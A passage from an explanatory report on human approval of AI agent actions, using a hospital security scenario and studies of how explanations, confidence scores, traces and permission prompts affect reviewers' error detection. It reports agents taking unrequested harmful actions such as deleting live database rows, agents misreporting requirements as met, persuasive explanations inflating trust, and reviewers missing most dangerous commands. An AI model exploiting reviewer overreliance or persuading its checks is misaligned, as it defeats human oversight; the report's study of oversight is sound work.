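The row about doing nothing is easy to forget, but rejecting a correct recommendation also has consequences. The row about sources should list any gaps, including records that the software has withheld from David, and give the age of each source. If the ward got a second computer in July that can access medication records, the equipment list from June is out of date, and the isolation is less disruptive than it looks. Researchers have run experiments to test whether a figure such as "41 of 50" improves people's decisions.

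Most of the AI's evidence doesn't fit in a request that David can read in a minute. AWS recommends saving the full context in durable storage before notifying the reviewer. The context includes the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. The reviewer should be able to open it from the same signed-in screen where they approve or refuse, with the most important facts highlighted. Saving it first also lets Oscar later open the same document that David had, even if the logs have changed since.

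AWS suggests sending people who approve by email a short-lived link to the document. The hospital would have to make the link and the approval request expire at the same time. If the link stops working after ten minutes but the "Approve" button works for an hour, David can approve a case whose evidence he can no longer open.

AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, and warns that review becomes a formality if they see only the proposed action. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from Claude Code's classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. People can be persuaded too, so David's screen should probably start with the log entries and show the AI's reasoning only when he opens it.

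### The suggestion page in Entra

The Conditional Access agent in Entra, which suggests changes to sign-in policies, has a much fuller screen than the one-line prompt. Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* describes these parts:

| Part of the page | What an administrator can see there |
|---|---|
| Summary | A short description of the policy, followed by its settings |
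| Policy changes | A list of the settings that would change, and the code of the whole policy with the changes highlighted |
| Affected users and applications | A file to download |
| Policy impact | A graph of sign-ins, with a sample of those that the policy would affect |
| Agent's activity | A map of the gaps the agent found, with links to the users concerned, and a written explanation |
| Notes | Comments that administrators leave for each other |

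The highlighted changes can show something that the summary leaves out. Suppose the agent suggests merging two of the hospital's overlapping policies, only one of which has an exception for on-call doctors. The summary "Merge two similar policies" sounds harmless, but the highlighted code would show that the merge removes the exception.

The impact graph helps an administrator check the suggestion against real behavior, but it can only include people who have signed in. The hospital may keep an emergency account that nobody has used for a year. A policy that locks this account out would look harmless on the graph, and the hospital would discover the problem in an emergency. Microsoft advises customers to exclude such accounts from their policies.

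Microsoft's guide doesn't mention an estimate of how sure the agent is, or a part of the page that explains what could happen if the administrator doesn't act. The administrator would have to work out the consequences from the security gap itself. For example, eight office workers without multifactor authentication may be less urgent than one administrator without it.

Someone who isn't ready to decide can snooze a suggestion, which hides it for 14 days. Microsoft recommends this for suggestions from the agent's "deep analysis", which may have large effects, along with adding a note to explain the reasoning. Snoozing is better than a hurried approval, but any gap the agent found stays open in the meantime.

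New policies start with a trial in report-only mode. Even in this mode, a policy that requires devices to meet certain standards may cause repeated requests to select a certificate on Apple or Android devices. Microsoft also offers a stricter setting under which the agent needs approval even to create a report-only policy.

A change to an existing policy has no such trial. When the administrator selects "Apply suggestion", the agent changes the policy itself. The administrator therefore has more reason to study the details of a small change to a live policy than the details of a new policy.

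### How the layout favors an answer

On Entra's page for a new policy, "Turn on policy" has its own button. The options to snooze the suggestion, or to mark it as reviewed without applying it, are in a menu behind an arrow on that button, so declining takes two clicks instead of one. The difference is tiny for one suggestion, but it makes accepting seem normal to a hurried administrator.

For a change to an existing policy, Microsoft puts an "Apply suggestion" button on the first page, so an administrator can accept without opening the highlighted changes. A second button, "Approve suggested changes", is at the bottom of the page that shows them. The second position is better because administrators at least have to pass the changes to reach the button.

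The agent can announce new suggestions in Microsoft Teams, but people have to follow a link to the suggestion in Entra to approve it. This is less convenient than an "Approve" button in the chat, but it puts the evidence on the screen before anyone can act.

Defender's Action center lets staff approve several actions of the same type at once, so they can approve actions without opening them to see the evidence. To see an action's details, staff have to click its row. Microsoft's instructions warn them not to click the check box, which only selects the action.

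Suppose each recommended isolation has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a batch of twenty contains at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A batch of twenty therefore probably contains an isolation that David should reject, even though each one looks safe.

Actions of the same type can also differ greatly in risk, as when one batch isolates nineteen office laptops and a computer in intensive care. The sixty infected emails are better suited to bulk approval because they all carry the same attachment, so Emma can judge them with one piece of evidence. The hospital could allow bulk approval only for actions that have the same cause and don't affect patient care. It could also make bulk rejection as easy as bulk approval, so that David doesn't have to dismiss twenty false alarms one at a time.

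### Unequal effort at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It recommends which case an official should consider next and for what action. The official accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and otherwise rejects it.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The group argues that officials with heavy targets and backlogs have a strong incentive to accept because it takes much less work.

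The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret. The ministry made these points:

- IPIC only makes recommendations, and officials are free to reject them. The user guides encourage them to do so if an action is not appropriate.
- There are no targets for how many recommendations officials accept or reject.
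- Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action. Staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.
- IPIC "is not trained", and it does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

This is all consistent with what Privacy International found about the effort of rejecting a recommendation. An official may have no target for acceptances but still have to finish a certain number of cases. The extra step after acceptance is a stronger point, because it also takes effort and gives staff a second chance to notice a mistake. But staff who see the first click as the decision may treat the second step as data entry.

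The time limits could also make mistakes harder to correct. An official who wrongly rejects a case has longer to reconsider than one who wrongly accepts it, although a wrong acceptance may do more harm to the person concerned.

Neither document gives the share of recommendations that officials accept, so the effect of the design is unknown. The ministry's remark that IPIC is not trained suggests that it applies human-written rules instead of learning from data. This matters little here, because a required explanation takes the same effort whatever produced the recommendation.

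The regulator accepted the ministry's description of the tool and let the ministry withhold the disputed passages. The case concerned access to documents, so the regulator did not have to decide whether officials review the recommendations properly. Privacy International (2025) filed a formal complaint about that question in August 2025, covering both IPIC and a tool for decisions on GPS ankle tags. The complaint calls such features "design nudges", according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. In October 2026, the survey in *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still included IPIC among the systems that the government was testing or using.

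Asking David why he rejected a recommendation can help the hospital correct its AI, for example if he keeps rejecting isolations because the equipment list is out of date. But asking only about rejections is a problem. The hospital could also ask for a reason when he approves, though people may type anything to get past the box, like the access reviewer who filled every box with question marks. Choosing from a short list of reasons would take less effort. For serious actions, David could instead have to name the fact that convinced him, such as "contact with unfamiliar server".

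### What an approval covers

After David clicks "Approve", the software should carry out the action he saw and nothing else. If he approves action a₀ at time t₀, the software should run an action a at time t only if all of these are true:

- a = a₀, including the target and every setting
- t ≤ t₀ + d, where d is how long the approval lasts
- the software has not already used this approval

The software can check the first condition by calculating a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It stores the fingerprint with the approval, then calculates a new one from the action just before running it and compares the two. If the AI has replaced WARD4-PC2 with WARD4-PC3 in the meantime, the codes differ and David has to decide again.

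EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 applies a similar rule, known as "dynamic linking", to online payments. When customers have to confirm a payment, they must see the amount and the payee. The resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, and a change to either cancels it. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees. The hospital's bulk approvals could follow the same principle, so that approving twenty isolations covers only the twenty named computers and not any added to the list later.

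GitHub applies the idea to code by cancelling Copilot's approval of a pull request if the code changes afterwards. The developer can then request a new review. Each repository has long been able to switch on the same rule for approvals by people. Without it, Priya could get a colleague's approval for one version of her isolation list and merge another.

Strict cancellation can be annoying. If Priya corrects a spelling mistake after approval, her colleague has to approve again and may do so without looking. The screen can show only what has changed since the last approval, so that the second review takes a few seconds.

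Some requests describe what to act on instead of listing it. Suppose Emma approves the deletion of "all messages with this attachment" when there are sixty, and thirty more arrive before the deletion starts. She would probably want the software to delete those too. But if the AI has matched the attachment by its file name, "referral.pdf", the extra thirty may be genuine. The request should make clear whether she is approving a list or a description. If it is a description, the software could ask her again once the number of messages passes a limit.

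A standing approval covers future actions before anyone has proposed them. A person approves a pattern once, and matching actions then run without another request. AWS considers this useful for routine work if the pattern names a specific command, type of setting or resource. Riskier actions should not qualify, or people should have to reconfirm the approval regularly. AWS advises against approving every future action of a given type, since this removes human oversight from all of them. David could safely give standing approval for virus scans on office laptops, but not for "all device actions".

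One click in Entra can also start a series of changes. By default, the agent's new policies reach users in phases, with a set number of days between phases. Microsoft advises customers to avoid starting a phase on a weekend or holiday, in case they need to pause the rollout. The approver has to monitor the rollout after the click or arrange for someone else to do so.

The click can also give the administrator a lasting permission as a side effect. If an administrator approves a suggestion to add users to a policy, Entra creates a group for those users and makes the administrator its owner. Group owners can normally add and remove members, so the administrator may keep some control over who the policy covers. If they later change jobs, the hospital also needs to remove their ownership of the group.

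### Requests that expire and actions that staff can undo

A pending request can go out of date before anyone answers it. At 23:14, David has good reason to isolate WARD4-PC2. By 07:00, a technician may have replaced the computer, and approving the request would disconnect a clean machine. The software should give each request a deadline and recheck the main facts if someone answers late.

The hospital also needs a rule for requests that nobody has answered by the deadline. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, passing the request to management, or defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. Blocking is a better default for a payment than for isolating a computer, so the hospital should send the request to Farah, then to the head of security. If neither answers, the hospital could isolate ordinary laptops automatically and leave ward computers connected until it reaches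 someone.

Being able to undo an action gives the hospital another chance to correct a mistake. Microsoft lists ten kinds of device action that Defender's Action center tracks, and notes that staff can undo two of them: isolating a device and restricting which programs it can run. Staff undo actions from the "History" tab, which lists past actions.

An "undo" button doesn't reverse the consequences of isolating a computer, since a nurse may have given a medicine from memory while it was offline. The approval request should therefore describe what will remain after an undo, as David's does. The software should also tell the ward how to request an undo, because the nurses will notice a mistaken isolation long before David does.

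### What the record should hold

AWS recommends logging who reviewed the action, when they received the request and answered it, what they decided and whether the request passed to someone else. To reconstruct David's decision, Oscar needs a few more details:

| Entry | David's case |
|---|---|
| Origin | The AI proposed the action, and no person had requested it |
| Exact action | Isolate WARD4-PC2 |
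| Screen | Saved copy of the request; David opened the network log but not the email log |
| Times | Request received at 23:14, approved at 23:19 |
| Decision | Approved after the ward had printed its medication charts |
| Result | Isolated at 23:20; Farah reconnected the computer at 01:05 |

The two times can show that an approval was careless. If David had approved a page of evidence after three seconds, he could hardly have read it. But a longer gap doesn't prove that he was careful, because he might have spent five minutes studying the case or doing something unrelated.

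A log can also contain the wrong name. According to Microsoft, Entra logs the agent's actions under either the name of whoever enabled the agent or the agent's own identity. Suppose the hospital's head of IT enabled the agent in March, and in November another administrator approves a suggestion that locks out the night staff. The log entry for that change may carry the name of the head of IT, who had nothing to do with it. If the agent has a separate identity, the entry carries only the agent's name. Another log may show who clicked, but Oscar has to know that he needs it and be able to match the two entries.

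The same problem can arise when an organisation builds its own approval screen. In one design that AWS describes, the process pauses and issues a token that identifies the waiting task. The approval application shows the request to the reviewer and sends the token back with the answer. Because the application uses its own credentials for this, AWS advises customers to log the reviewer's identity and reasons in the application as well. If the hospital approves changes in ServiceNow and the agent carries them out in Entra, both systems should record the same request number.

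When Defender skips a duplicate email approval, the "History" tab doesn't show the action details, according to Microsoft. If Emma gave the second approval, Oscar might not be able to tell from that tab what she had approved.

Finally, the record has to remain available after the AI that produced it is removed. When a customer removes the Conditional Access agent, Microsoft deletes the agent's activity and suggestions but leaves the resulting policies in place. Microsoft also suggests removing and re-enabling the agent if it fails because the account it runs under lacks permanent permissions. An administrator who follows this advice could erase the reasons for a year of policy changes, so the hospital should save a copy of the record first.

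## Whether explanations and confidence scores help reviewers catch errors

David's full request for WARD4-PC2 shows him the AI's reasons, sources and track record. He will probably feel better informed than he would with the one-line prompt, but he may not make better decisions. An aid like this helps if reviewers reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. The share of wrong recommendations they reject is their detection rate.

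Suppose David reviews 100 recommended isolations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These invented figures show how four versions of the screen might affect him:

| What the screen adds | Right ones approved (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| A persuasive explanation | 76 | 6 | 90 | 82 |
| A general warning | 52 | 14 | 58 | 66 |
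| Evidence he can check | 68 | 14 | 74 | 82 |

With the persuasive explanation, David approves more recommendations, probably decides faster, and would say he trusts the AI more. He also makes more correct decisions, because most of the recommendations are right, but he approves 14 wrong isolations instead of 10. The general warning raises his detection rate, but he also refuses 12 more correct isolations. Only the evidence he can check passes the test, and it leaves his approval rate at 74%. A hospital that measured only trust, speed or approvals would not notice the improvement.

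### The cost of checking

Early experiments on AI explanations had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers if they had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, but they disliked working this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

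Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, which would account for these results. Finding a path through a maze can take a long time, but if the AI highlights a path, a person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, however, highlighting a path to one exit may be useless because it doesn't show how far away the others are. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

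Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the comparisons after the results were published, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

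Many explanations describe the facts that influenced the AI, and this can reassure reviewers even when the answer is wrong. If David reads that "the traffic resembles earlier intrusions", he has nothing to check. With a link to the 14 log entries, he can see in seconds whether the computer contacted the server.

People also skip checks that they could make. A reviewer has reason to check a recommendation if:

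q × L > v

Here q is how likely the reviewer thinks the recommendation is to be wrong, L is what they would lose by approving a wrong one, and v is the time or effort checking takes. Suppose David thinks there is a 10% chance that an isolation is wrong, and would give up 20 minutes to prevent a wrong one. He will spend up to two minutes checking. If a link cuts the check from five minutes to one, he will check. But if a fluent explanation also lowers his estimate to 2%, he will spend at most 24 seconds, so he will skip the one-minute check.

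### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both aids on 308 US adults recruited online. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
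|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more of both. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit for wrong answers, as in David's case. Detection rates were low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong without help.

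Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI gave a right answer without sources, 28.2% of participants wanted to ask one if the answer included an explanation, compared with 71.4% if it didn't.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Checking a contradiction on the screen takes almost no effort, so designers should be wary of smoothing out an AI's explanations, because this could remove contradictions that help reviewers catch errors.

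Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When participants did open one, they took about twice as long and still accepted most wrong answers, but they rejected 37.0% of them, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. Some of this difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

### Confidence scores and highlighted doubts

An AI can also show how sure it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions. The AI's answers were wrong half the time, and participants could follow its links or search the web. Each of four groups saw a different display:

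| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words, which was meant to show people where to be careful, made them agree with the AI more often. When participants saw a score for each step, they searched the web less and opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

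The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and such models are often confident when they are wrong. More accurate scores might help more, but they would still have a limit. If David reads "Of its last 50 recommendations of this kind, 41 were right", he knows to expect mistakes, but he would see the same figure on right and wrong recommendations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. The score is more useful for choosing which requests to check first.

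Other studies of highlighting have had better results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one laboratory study in which highlighting helped people catch errors, and another in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance. However, the measures tested in the second study often slowed people down and did not reliably help them both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that highlighting some passages may also lead readers to assume someone has checked the rest. Its scores show the least uncertainty when a model makes the same false claim every time. If David's screen highlights "unfamiliar server", he may check the server and accept the unhighlighted text about which computers can open medication records.

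### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found traces long, repetitive and hard to connect to the conclusion.

Palod and colleagues tested traces on five groups of 25 high school graduates. Participants judged AI answers to problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

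| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and rejected about as many wrong ones. The description fits the one-sided arguments better. Participants who saw these rated them helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than for any other kind of explanation, but rejected the fewest wrong answers.

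Reviewers who saw arguments for and against an answer caught the highest share of wrong answers and also accepted more of the right ones. The result is promising but uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the improvement over showing the answer alone was about seven judgments, which could easily be chance.

These participants still saw the AI's verdict. Fok and Weld describe a further step, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. David might see the reasons to isolate the computer, block the server or wait, and then choose. This would keep him more active in the decision, but it gives up some of the speed that makes a recommendation useful.

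Traces can work well when each step is easy to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes to examine short solutions by GPT-5, some with one planted error. The solutions had about four steps on average. Three of the six formats they compared were:

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions | Participants who preferred it |
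|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Participants were much worse at finding errors with the most popular format than with plain steps. Each participant checked each format only once, so a few different answers would have changed the detection rates noticeably. Even so, the hospital shouldn't choose David's screen by asking which version he likes.

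### Summaries of what an agent did

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it asks for approval, so the reviewer usually relies on a log or summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

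The second study compared shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full log and linked each item to the evidence for it:

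| Measure | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The effect on accuracy was small (0.18), and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface may have improved or reduced accuracy. The time saving was larger (−0.65), but its interval also included zero. The clearest effect was that people became more confident when they were wrong (0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

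Green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the log was wrong. On David's screen, a tick should appear beside "no effect on patients" only if something other than the AI has confirmed it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program in Python to supervise a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

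Participants readily spotted defects that made a test fail. Hidden defects took more work to catch. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught one, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code.

### Results that the cost of checking doesn't explain

Sources, contradictions and failed tests help reviewers more than confidence scores do because they reduce the effort of checking a recommendation. Checking effort accounts less well for some of the other results.

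In the study by Kim and colleagues, people rejected 24.2% of wrong answers when they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% when there were no sources. The gap is small and may reflect differences between the people in each group, but it suggests that links can have some effect even when nobody opens them. Arguments for and against also gave people no easy way to verify the answer. If they do help, they probably do so by raising doubt (q) rather than by making the answer easier to check (v).

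The new agent interface seems to have made checking easier without improving accuracy much. One reason may be that people checked whatever was easy to check. They often confirmed the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Some wondered whether the agent had overlooked better websites, but they could not tell from its log.

An easy check therefore helps only if it covers the part that is wrong. A reviewer can use the 14 log entries to confirm that WARD4-PC2 contacted the server, but not that the equipment list is up to date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking what an explanation lets a reviewer check that was previously unavailable or took too much effort to check. For the equipment list, the ward's phone number may be more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

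The effort of checking also depends on the reviewer's knowledge. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught 57% of hidden defects and beginners caught 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The experiments on sources, confidence scores and traces used laypeople or people recruited in university classes. The technology employees knew about agents, but they judged things such as the price of aquarium passes. None of these experiments tested professionals approving actions in their own jobs. An experienced approver may know exactly which fact to check, but may also have many other requests waiting.

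### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The order in which reviewers see information may matter as much as the information itself. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. None of the language-model experiments above compared the two orders, so the evidence for having reviewers decide first comes mainly from older work, such as that of Buçinca and colleagues.

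According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduces overreliance but does not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. This approach seems closer to the general warning in David's table than to the evidence he can check. Fok and Weld add that such measures take more time and mental effort, although easily verified evidence might reduce the burden.

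If David receives 40 requests in a shift and needs two extra minutes to form his own view of each, he spends 80 minutes on this step. If he does it only for the four that affect patient care, he spends eight. An intruder also gets two more minutes each time, so the hospital might skip the step when an attack is spreading quickly.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is also harder to arrange for approvals than for quiz questions. David knows from the request itself that the AI has proposed something. The screen could hide the proposed action, show him the log entries, and ask whether he would isolate the computer, block the server or wait. But if the AI chose those entries, they may still steer him towards its answer, so he needs to be able to search the full log himself.

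A simpler measure is to keep the "Approve" button inactive for a short time. A 15-second delay would add only ten minutes in total to David's 40 requests. However, the delay gives him no new information, and he could spend it looking at his phone. It is most likely to help if the screen shows something he can check in 15 seconds.

For isolations in intensive care, the hospital could combine the two approaches. David would first record what he would do, then see the AI's recommendation with a link to the evidence for each claim. If he had chosen to wait and the AI recommends isolation, he has a good reason to phone the ward and investigate the disagreement.

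## How often reviewers approve wrong recommendations

Suppose the hospital's records show that David approves 97% of the isolations the AI recommends. The rate could be that high because David isn't really checking them or because the AI is very good, and the head of security can't tell which from the figure alone.

### Why approval rates mislead

The share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects depends on three things:

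rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is one minus the rejection rate.

A rejection rate of 3% fits a perfect reviewer whose AI is wrong 3% of the time. It also fits a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer rejects about 1.8% of the right recommendations:

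0.10 × 0.136 + 0.90 × 0.018 ≈ 0.03

The table shows these two reviewers and a third, each with 1,000 recommendations:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Total rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Careless | 100 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 86 |
| Rejects only obvious errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

If Farah checked all the rejections, she could identify the careless reviewer, because 16 of the 30 would be mistakes. But the other two reviewers' rejections are all correct, so she couldn't tell those two apart without knowing which approved recommendations were wrong.

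A change in the approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in a post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

To measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. They can plant errors, use errors discovered later, or track the outcome of each decision. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a bad outcome doesn't always mean the decision was wrong.

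### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

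Only 143 testers refused the command, which is 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check, which screens commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
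| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check therefore missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the check's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose at random when to show each tester the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

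The decline resembles the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, but these testers started below the lowest point of that curve. If David caught 17% of errors in his first 50 requests and 5% after that, he would catch 1.1 of the ten wrong recommendations in the earlier example, instead of 7.2.

The sample is large enough that chance matters little. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human detection rate runs from about 12% to 16%. There are better reasons for caution:

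- The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command would have cost them nothing. Developers may be more careful with their own projects.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the study gives d but not f.
- The result depends on which dangerous commands the study used. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, the check missed 17%, compared with 11% here.
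- Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to support a change it was making to the product.

None of these is likely to explain a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%. The study is strong evidence that people who answer a stream of routine prompts miss most of the dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about David, who might receive ten requests in a shift, each with a page of evidence.

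### How people use permission prompts at work

The 97% approval rate comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, where nobody knows how many commands were harmful. If users caught 13.6% of harmful commands, as the testers did, and never refused a harmless one, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of commands were harmful (0.03 ÷ 0.136). If all their refusals were mistakes or changes of mind, there may have been no harmful commands. The true share is presumably close to the bottom of this range, but it can't be calculated from the approval rate alone.

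Many commands run without human review, so there is no decision to measure. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either run Claude Code without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An organisation that relies on developers to review an agent's commands should first find out whether those developers still receive the prompts.

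Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

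This comparison is less convincing than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of serious cases per 1,000 sessions in each mode.

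Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted the main finding the day after Anthropic published it. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which removes the need for someone to catch an action such as deleting a database.

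Anthropic's earlier post also limits the comparison, because it describes switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Before replacing David with an automated check, a hospital would need to know whether he reviews every recommendation carefully, and it couldn't learn that from his approval rate.

### Doctors who review AI drafts and advice

In experiments, doctors miss many errors, even though they know far more about their patients' illnesses than most people know about an AI's commands, and even though a missed error can injure someone.

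Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 study by researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages and edited them as they saw fit. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
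- no warning about urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI's drafts. Five caught the error about the child, and only one caught all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

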